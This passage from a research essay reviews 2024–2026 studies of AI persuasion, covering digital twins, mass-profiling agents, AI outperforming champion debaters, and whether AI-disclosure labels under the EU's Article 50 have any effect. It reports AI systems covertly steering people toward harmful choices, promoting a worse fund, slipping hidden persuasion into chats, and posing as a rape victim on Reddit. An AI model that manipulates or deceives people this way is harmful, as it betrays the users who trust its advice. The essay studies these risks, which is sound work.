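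A score near 85 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a model does without the interview. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this. A "digital twin" is a language model given data about a real person so that it can answer for them. Peng and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and habits. In the first study of these twins, the dataset's creators had reported 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent after dividing by people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and asked their twins the same questions.

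They measured the gap between the twin's answer and the person's as a share of the scale's range, then subtracted it from 1 to get accuracy. If the twin answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the person answers 5, accuracy is 0.833. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether the twins predict who will give higher answers than others.

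| What the model had to go on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The question and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The question and the person's 500 or so earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. Without any information about the person, the model's accuracy was 0.105 higher than that of random answers. Adding everything the person had told the researchers in well over two hours of surveys raised it by only another 0.014. The difference in accuracy between twins built from all the survey answers and twins built from demographic facts alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

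The correlations show a clearer benefit, though a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy does not. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might guess 3 for both, while a full twin might guess 3 and 5. All four guesses are off by one point, but only the twin correctly ranks the second person above the first. That ranking could be useful to a seller who only wants to know which customers to approach.

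The twins also stayed too close to the model's standard answers. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins also tended to be too rational. They often had perfect knowledge where people did not, and they failed to reproduce some familiar biases, such as a preference for the middle option. They did not favour the default choice in a new experiment, though they strongly favoured it in a classic version that was probably in the model's training data. A twin that lacks a buyer's weaknesses would be of little use to someone who wanted to exploit them.

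Peng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best results, including a correlation of 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1 on a setting that removes most randomness from its answers. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may understate what current models can do, but similar results continue to appear. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from text those people had written. The predictions often stayed close to what the models would have guessed about anyone, and a low average error hid this. GPT-4 did best, but only for certain traits.

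Predicting how a crowd will answer is a different task from predicting how one person will. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes two small open models trained on 2.9 million answers from 210 social-science experiments. On studies they had never seen, both matched the overall spread of human answers more closely than GPT-4o did. That would help an advertiser choose one slogan for a whole country, but not predict what a particular person will think of it.

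### Finding out what a person has not said

AI systems are much better at collecting facts about people. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, 2026). AI agents matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median guess was that a human would have needed 30 hours to produce one. In one case the agent worked out a home address from the letters and numbers in a family's email domain. In another it compared the dates of two relationships and exposed an affair that the volunteer had thought was well hidden.

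The volunteers already knew where they lived and whom they had slept with. A dossier of such facts gives a persuader an advantage because the person it describes doesn't expect the persuader to have it, not because it tells her anything new. Solove's worry about combined data has largely come true.

Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Defense to Advocacy* that AI is enlarging a person's "Blind Spot", meaning what others know about her that she does not know herself. The term comes from the Johari Window, a psychological diagram that sorts what can be known about someone by whether she knows it and whether others do. Notice and consent offer little protection in this area, because a user can decide whether to reveal a fact only if she is aware of it. They add that privacy law mostly regulates data collection, so a person often has the right to correct a false fact but not to contest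 what a company infers from a true one.

It is hard to say how large this Blind Spot has become. In an example that Wei and colleagues call frequently cited, the American retailer Target sent maternity coupons to a customer before her family knew she was pregnant, but she presumably knew already. Their other examples are better, such as the risk that someone will go bankrupt or become addicted. A lender with millions of records can estimate the risk of bankruptcy more accurately than most borrowers can, just as an insurer knows more than a driver about the chance of an accident. But these estimates are based on how similar people tend to fare.

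Motives are harder to score. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers motives from long records of people's computer use. It links observations that seem unrelated, such as volunteering for extra work and leaving urgent tasks unfinished, then repeats the process on its own conclusions. In a test with 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, its conclusions scored higher than an earlier method's for depth (1.17 against −0.37) and lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), though Zhao and colleagues do not consider this difference a loss of accuracy. They note that people often struggle to state their own motives, and hope the system will tell people things they had not realised.

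It is hard to test whether an AI system understands people's motives better than they do, because nobody has a verified record of those motives to compare with its answers. People may say that an explanation of their behaviour rings true because it is true, or only because it is plausible. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely endorsed reasons for choices they had not made. A system that produced convincing but false accounts of someone's motives could therefore score well on a test that relied on that person's agreement. It might also be a more dangerous persuader than an accurate system, because the person could come to accept its false description of them.

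*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on two years of research with more than 80,000 participants. In an inference game covering 5,060 conversations, humans were right 53 percent of the time and the best general-purpose model about 57 percent. Openly available models with extra training for the task scored up to 74 percent.

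Four points is a small lead over people who were not very good at the game. If a blind guess had an even chance of being right, the humans did little better than guessing. The 17-point gap between the specially trained models and the best general one is more worrying, because it means an ordinary chatbot's performance is a poor guide to what a company could achieve by training a model on its own customer records. Even so, the game compares AI systems with other humans, not with a person's knowledge of herself.

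### Choosing the message that will move her

Even an accurate model of a person may add little to persuasion. To choose between two messages, a system has to predict how differently that person would respond to each, and nobody ever observes both responses at the same moment. It is also hard to tailor a message so that it persuades someone better than a good general message would.

Suppose half of all vacuum-cleaner buyers worry about allergies and the other half want a bargain. A message about allergies raises the chance of a sale by 12 percentage points among the worriers and 8 among the bargain hunters. A message about price raises it by 8 points among the worriers and 9 among the bargain hunters. If a chatbot sends everyone the allergy message, it gains 10 points on average. If it could sort buyers perfectly and send each the better message, it would gain 10.5. If it sorted only 74 percent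 of them correctly, it would gain 9.85, which is less than it gains by sending everyone the allergy message. Tailoring the message would help only if the chatbot sorted more than 80 percent of buyers correctly.

A personal model would be far more useful with other numbers, for instance if the allergy message put bargain hunters off altogether. Experiments can measure how much people differ in their responses, but the two best-known ones seem to disagree.

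In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 Americans debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Topics ranged from whether the penny should stay in circulation to affirmative action in college admissions. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, argued for an assigned side in about ten minutes of timed rounds, and then rated their agreement again. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

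When GPT-4 had these six facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7 percent higher than in debates between two people without them. Odds differ from probability, so if a third of people moved towards a human opponent, this increase would mean that about 48 percent moved towards GPT-4. Without the facts, the odds were 21.3 percent higher for GPT-4, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human debaters did not benefit from having the facts. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, with 900 participants, gave almost the same main result.

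*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three much larger experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and seven turns. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

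Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in several ways. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Others had extra training on conversations paired with this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age and political party. In another version, a second model used the same data to predict which of several draft replies would persuade the participant most, and the system sent that one. Burtell and Woodside had anticipated this way of selecting replies.

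Across the experiments, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in people's views. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any experiment, while other changes added much more.

| Change to the system | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
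| Choosing among draft replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

Of the eight strategies tried, telling the model to use evidence worked best, apparently because the model then made more checkable claims per conversation. Strategies that depend on finding the right appeal for the listener, such as reframing an issue in terms of their moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

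The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Salvi and colleagues' 81.7 percent increase in odds compares GPT-4 given personal data with human debaters, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with a machine. Dividing the odds ratio for GPT-4 with the data (1.817) by the one without it (1.213) isolates the effect of the data, which raised the odds by about 50 percent. That estimate is very uncertain because each of these groups had only 150 debates. The true effect could be small, and Hackenburg and colleagues could measure small effects because they had nearly a hundred times as many participants.

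A timed debate with an assigned side also differs considerably from a chat about one's own opinions. More importantly, a model with no prior information about someone can still respond to what she says. By the third turn of a conversation about immigration, it has read her objections and can answer them. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured what prior information adds when the person is already revealing a good deal, which may be why it added so little. Prior information ought to matter more for a single advertisement or email, where the recipient has had no chance to speak.

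Results for written messages are also mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages matched to people's personality or values did better than generic ones, but also large studies in which targeting added little to a strong general message. It also warns that how persuasive people find a message and how much they change their minds are separate outcomes. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in only one of two experiments. Appeals written to fit the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both, as the vacuum-cleaner example predicts.

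The claim that AI systems know people better than people know themselves is only partly true today. AI systems can assemble facts that people thought were private and estimate some risks better than the person concerned. With special training, they can also draw inferences that most humans miss. But they do not yet predict most individuals' answers much better than a guess based on age, income and politics. The digital-twin studies never asked people to predict their own answers, so they could not show that AI predicts those answers better than the people themselves. Knowing more about someone has so far made AI only slightly more persuasive in conversation.

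This weakens the version of the collapse argument in which the chatbot defeats the buyer because it has understood her in particular, but it does not make her much safer. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study did not notice an influence that worked on people in general, and most of the gains in persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from methods that would work on almost anyone.

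### Assistants that remember for years

These experiments used little personal data. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six facts, and the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had at most a dozen or so items and a short written reflection. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports the view that personalisation needs richer data, such as personality traits and moral values, and notes that commercial assistants already store memories of their users and tailor answers to them.

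*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came somewhat closer to everyday use. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a control group's had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it had information about them. Personalisation did affect some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. If people tell a personalised assistant more, its model of them improves as they use it, though five days is too short to show the long-term effect.

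These chatbots were giving advice and had no instructions to persuade anyone, so the study does not show how well memory would serve a persuader. The political experiments do not show this either, because the model had no record of how the same person had responded to earlier attempts. An assistant that had worked for the buyer for three years would have such a record. It might cover several hundred suggestions, made in different words and at different times of day, and it would show which ones she had followed. It would therefore be direct evidence of how she responds to one message rather than another, which digital twins fail to predict. It would also cover the evenings when she was tired or had just quarrelled with her sister, the momentary weaknesses that Cohen feared a system would learn to recognise.

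An assistant's record of how a user responded to past suggestions might still be of little use. People change, most suggestions are never repeated under the same conditions, and much of what looks like a personal pattern in a few hundred choices will be chance. To test whether the record helps, researchers would have to follow the same people for many months, randomly vary how much the assistant can remember, and measure whether users follow its suggestions more often when it remembers more. They could also ask users to predict which suggestions they would follow, and compare those predictions with the assistant's.

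## How persuasive are AI systems now, and can people judge what they are told?

AI systems can be persuasive even when they know very little about the person they are talking to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested such systems against the best human persuaders they could recruit. (Hackenburg also led the earlier study of 19 language models.) The 2026 results bear on the collapse argument's premises about superhuman persuasion and judgement.

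### Contests with debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a human or a language model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. They measured persuasion as the change in agreement beyond that of a control group, which chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

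The researchers gave the human side several advantages. They ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. The most persuasive people in every group except the random crowd workers could win up to £1,000.

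| Human persuaders | Change in views, in percentage points | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their own conversations marked with how far each person's view had moved, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims but were only 1 point more persuasive than before, a difference that could have been chance. No individual debater seems to have matched the AI either. The highest individual estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 4 points below the AI's.

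Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Roughly half of the opponents who talked to an AI did not come to support the proposal, which is about as close as the experiments come to measuring whether people can stay unmoved. Knowing the subject gave people only a little protection against AI's added persuasiveness. AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew a good deal about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

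The fourth experiment tested what people would do as well as what they thought. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn about refusal from the result, since few people try hard to keep twenty pence they had not expected.

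### Why the AI systems won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore restricted the AI to the debaters' pace in some conversations, limiting its replies to about 55 words and delaying them by about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. The restricted conversations lasted as many turns as the unrestricted ones, so people leaving early does not explain the drop. At the same length and pace, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared champion debater, and its advantage came from saying far more in the same time.

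Most of what it added was factual. The cap cut claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, average claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasion. When the researchers compared conversations with similar numbers of claims, they could no longer detect an AI advantage over humans. People who talked with the capped AI also rated it lower, mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much it taught them. Their ratings of how well it made them feel understood fell only about half as much.

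The evidence for claim density is weaker than the 89 percent suggests. That figure comes from 13 averages and is much less informative about any one conversation. The cap changed message length, the wait between messages and the number of claims together, so we cannot tell which mattered. It also gave people a minute and a half to think of objections before the next message arrived. The coached debaters raised their claim density by half but became little more persuasive.

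Even if the claims are what persuade people, they could work in several ways. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A buyer who is persuaded by a particular reason may have weighed each one they read, but a buyer who is impressed that the chatbot has twelve reasons for its choice isn't judging the reasons at all. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell these possibilities apart. If people were weighing each claim well, though, false claims ought to persuade them less than true ones.

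### Telling true claims from false ones

False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to identify each factual claim and check it against the web, and they asked people afterwards whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense of being lied to was 0.05, which means that the share of false claims explained only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people felt lied to. False claims were as strongly correlated as true claims with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

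These are the study's most important results for the collapse argument because they directly concern people's ability to judge what they are told. They are not very surprising, since 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and most people don't know offhand whether a statistic about British housing or prisons is right.

These results have limits. The researchers did not randomly assign which claims would be false, so the comparison is only a correlation. People rated the honesty of a whole conversation, which is harder than rating a single statement, and any mistakes by the automated checker would have pushed the correlation towards zero. The models did differ widely in accuracy, though, so there were differences to notice. Most importantly, people had no notice of any kind, so they did not know whether they were talking to an AI, or that someone had instructed it to change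 their minds. The study therefore shows that unaided judgement is poor, but not how much a notice would improve it.

People might judge advice better when they know the adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) by having each participant consult the same assistant five times. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with the assistant, which argued for answers the researchers had assigned. Some assistants were right every time, some half the time and some never.

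When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed an assistant that had always been right 67 percent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth made an assistant more persuasive only if the participant already felt very sure of the answer. In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

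The questions were unusually hard. Students in a trial run got 47 percent of them right, worse than tossing a coin, so the wrong answer must often have seemed more sensible. People would presumably resist wrong answers better on subjects where their instincts are good. Still, the effect of feedback is large, and it suggests a way to protect people who cannot follow the arguments. The judge in the prosecutor example was safe on average because she knew how often a "guilty" report was wrong. Someone who sees how an assistant's advice turns out can learn from experience roughly how often it is wrong.

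Such feedback often comes late or not at all. The buyer may not need another vacuum cleaner for ten years, and someone who leaves her job on a chatbot's advice never learns how her life would have gone if she had stayed.

It would be some comfort if people at least judged well when they could work out the answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants a choice between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees. Suppose an investor pays in £100 a month. Fund A takes £1 from each payment and 10 percent of the final sum, while Fund B takes £5 and 5 percent. Before any growth, each payment is then worth:

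Fund A: (100 − 1) × 0.90 = £89.10

Fund B: (100 − 5) × 0.95 = £90.25

Growth multiplies both figures equally, so Fund B is better whatever the market does. (At £50 a month Fund A is better, with £44.10 against £42.75 for Fund B.) The real experiment used different numbers but the same structure, so a participant with a calculator could have found the right answer without predicting the market.

A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, when instructed to promote the better fund, raised the share of participants who chose it by 23.6 percentage points. When instructed to promote the worse fund, it lowered the share who chose the better one by 29.3 points. Human advisers on commission also steered people in both directions, but less. A chatbot presented as the bank's own reduced the share choosing the better fund by 13.6 points more than the human advisers did. Most of those advisers were amateurs, and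 the gap was smaller but still present in a further test with people who work in financial advice.

The participants knew that they were getting advice and were free to ignore it, so their mistakes look like failures of judgement. They could have checked the advice by doing sums that take a minute, but someone who has just read a fluent explanation of why the low commission matters most may not feel the need to.

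### Advisers with hidden aims

A separate problem is that people may not suspect an adviser's aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to talk through imaginary decisions with an AI adviser. The decisions were about purchases or emotional troubles, such as a conflict with someone. Each offered one good option and three harmful ones, for instance buying an excessive product or blaming oneself. One adviser tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of steering the person to a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a set of tactics from the psychological literature.

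In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 13 percent of the time after talking to the neutral adviser and about 42 percent of the time after talking to either of the others. In the financial scenarios, the figures were roughly a third and 60 percent. The tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, so a hidden aim was enough to increase harmful choices.

Between 76 and 87 percent of participants called the manipulative advisers helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives, but 29 percent of those who discussed money with the tactic-using adviser mentioned signs of one, compared with fewer than 10 percent in the emotional scenarios. People may take more care when they are spending their own money or quarrelling with a real sister. A direct question might also have drawn out more suspicion, though asking directly does not seem to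 help much. In a shopping experiment described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), fewer than one in five participants could identify which products the chatbot had been promoting.

Teaching people to recognise manipulative tactics might help less than hoped. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro covert goals in conversations with people about public policy, finance and health. The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model could change what people believed and did, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Someone who learns to spot flattery and false urgency may therefore detect them and still miss what is persuading her, which may be a long run of plausible facts if the work on claim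 density is right.

In the most notorious test of undetected persuasion, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds, without telling users about the experiment. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, and that the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to Asimov Addendum's newsletter *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (2025), Reddit threatened legal action and the university said it would not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot check the ranking. Linch thinks the lack of ethics makes the test more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow research ethics either. But the forum is unusually welcoming to persuaders, and the experiment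 is better evidence about whether people can detect AI than about how persuasive it is. Readers could not identify the AI from its posts with any confidence, and neither they nor a fact-checker could verify its invented life stories.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these figures describe people just after a conversation that researchers had arranged, and the effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 from the policy experiments rated the same proposals five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

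Persuasion's tendency to fade protects people without requiring them to detect or judge anything, but only in decisions they make later. A voter persuaded in May has mostly returned to her earlier view by November. But a buyer who orders a vacuum cleaner at the end of a chat, or clicks "I agree" to a new permission, decides while the effect is strongest, and the order or consent still stands after the effect fades.

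Persuasive conversations may also be rare outside experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they changed the chatbot's instructions for 1,422 of the voters. For the next eight weeks, whenever one of these users brought up jobs, money or a similar subject, the chatbot could slip in a sentence or two against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

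The eight-week covert campaign moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views differ). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. This explains only part of its smaller effect, because adjusting for users who never saw a mention raises the estimated effect only to 0.068. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers measured the open conversation's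 effect immediately afterwards, but many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the time they measured the covert effect. The covert effect was 0.099 among users who had talked about a relevant subject in the last 24 hours, though these users were not a random group.

Users in the covert group noticed the persuasion a little. On average they rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions, but that a determined company could do more, for example by training a model to persuade.

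People who had the open conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than a comparison group rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. They could hardly have missed the attempt, yet they moved ten times as far as the people who barely noticed. The open message was much stronger and might have worked better still on people who suspected nothing, so this does not prove that noticing is useless. But it does mean that detecting an attempt to persuade and resisting it are different abilities, and a notice that helps people detect persuasion may do little to help them resist it.

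Sceptics about AI persuasion mostly argue that people are hard to reach. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the difficulty is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, winning over a voter costs $48 to $75 with language models and about $100 by traditional methods. This saving is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

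Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. When one campaign sent chatbots to canvass voters by text message, 1.7 percent replied, and only 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand voters contacted. He also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This second argument is weak, because many things affect an election and an advertisement is not a conversation. The reply rate is better evidence because it comes from conversations, where AI does best in experiments.

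The easiest way for a voter to refuse persuasion is to ignore a text message, which she can do before hearing any argument she would need to judge. The evidence on reach shows that this still works very well. It does not help the vacuum-cleaner buyer, who started the conversation herself and asked about what the manufacturer had paid to influence. The chatbot already has her attention, and she expects it to recommend something. Her situation combines the hidden aim of the covert experiment with the long, focused conversation of the open one, which Velez and colleagues did not test together. The advice did work in the fund experiment, which came closer to that combination.

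### Is AI persuasion already superhuman?

Observers who largely agree on these facts still disagree about whether to call AI superhuman at persuasion. Tadepalli describes the leading models as superhuman at it "on paper". Linch estimated in October 2026 that AI's persuasive ability was between that of the median human and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. Linch's definition of persuasion is much broader than a chat about policy, and includes building relationships, spreading an ideology and changing what people think others believe. Linch also gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effect on the world than to the experiments.

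In December, Linch (2026) estimated in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that current systems rank between experts and the best humans at persuasion in laboratory conversations, and between the median human and the median professional everywhere else. One reason is that industries that depend on persuasion seem to have adopted language models no faster than other office work, whereas programmers adopted them very quickly once the models were good enough. Linch would call systems superhuman at persuasion if they were substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy.

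AI persuasion is superhuman in one setting, a short typed conversation between strangers, but not yet across many. That result also depends on which humans the AI was compared with. The canvassers had presumably learned to persuade people by talking, but in the experiment they had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues also stopped everyone from pasting in text, so debaters could not use paragraphs written in advance, which might have closed some of the gap in speed. They did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or anyone's friends or doctor. However, Linch notes that published studies lag behind the newest models and probably don't show all that a model can do.

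A superhuman persuader could be honest. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. An AI system could become far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the user and whoever runs the system. But nothing in the experiments suggests that current systems need to be right to persuade people. The chatbot that promoted the worse fund swayed people at least as much as the one that promoted the better fund.

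The collapse argument may hold even without a superhuman persuader. The amateur advisers in the fund experiment also talked people into the worse choice, much as Barron and Fries's advisers had misled investors. The capped AI, which persuaded no better than a coached debater, still moved views by almost 10 points. AI lets people meet a persuader that good more often, well before it surpasses the best humans in every setting. Few people will ever spend fifteen minutes with a champion debater who has prepared for their particular question, but a chatbot can offer the equivalent to anyone who asks which vacuum cleaner to buy.

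## Which notices reduce AI persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues' contests between AI and human persuaders did not show how much a notice would have helped people. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this. Their notices disclosed different things: that an AI was speaking, that some products were sponsored, what the AI's instructions were, or which tactic it had just used. The results vary too much to give a general answer about whether notices work.

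### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required most chatbots in the EU to identify themselves as AI. Its current wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires companies to design interactive AI systems so that people are told this clearly, no later than the first interaction. A company may omit the notice if someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI.

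The article also requires companies to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An organisation that uses AI to read people's emotions must tell them so, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it need not tell them why. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

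The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list manipulation at scale among the risks that Article 50 should reduce. The Commission's reasoning is that people who know they are talking to an AI can decide how far to trust it. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". But the notice only has to reveal that the speaker is not human. The Commission says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or buying, should also reveal whom they are acting for. Article 50 does not oblige the operator of the vacuum-cleaner chatbot to tell the buyer what it has instructed the chatbot to recommend.

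*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested identity disclosure on written messages. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a short argument by GPT-4o for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert did, and a third saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label and by 1 point compared with the human label, and both differences could easily be due to chance. People who saw the AI label also judged the message just as accurate and were just as willing to share it. The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than a legal notice would be, and the results don't rule out an effect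 of up to about 2 points compared with no label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the label a few days before Article 50 took effect, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot followed the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 19 models. One group saw no label. Another spent at least ten seconds on a page with the EU's "AI generated" badge, then saw a banner above and below the messages during the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label changing persuasion by more than 3.7 points in either direction.

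Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but they learned almost nothing new from it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 or 99 percent knew they had talked to a chatbot. Almost 30 percent of people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

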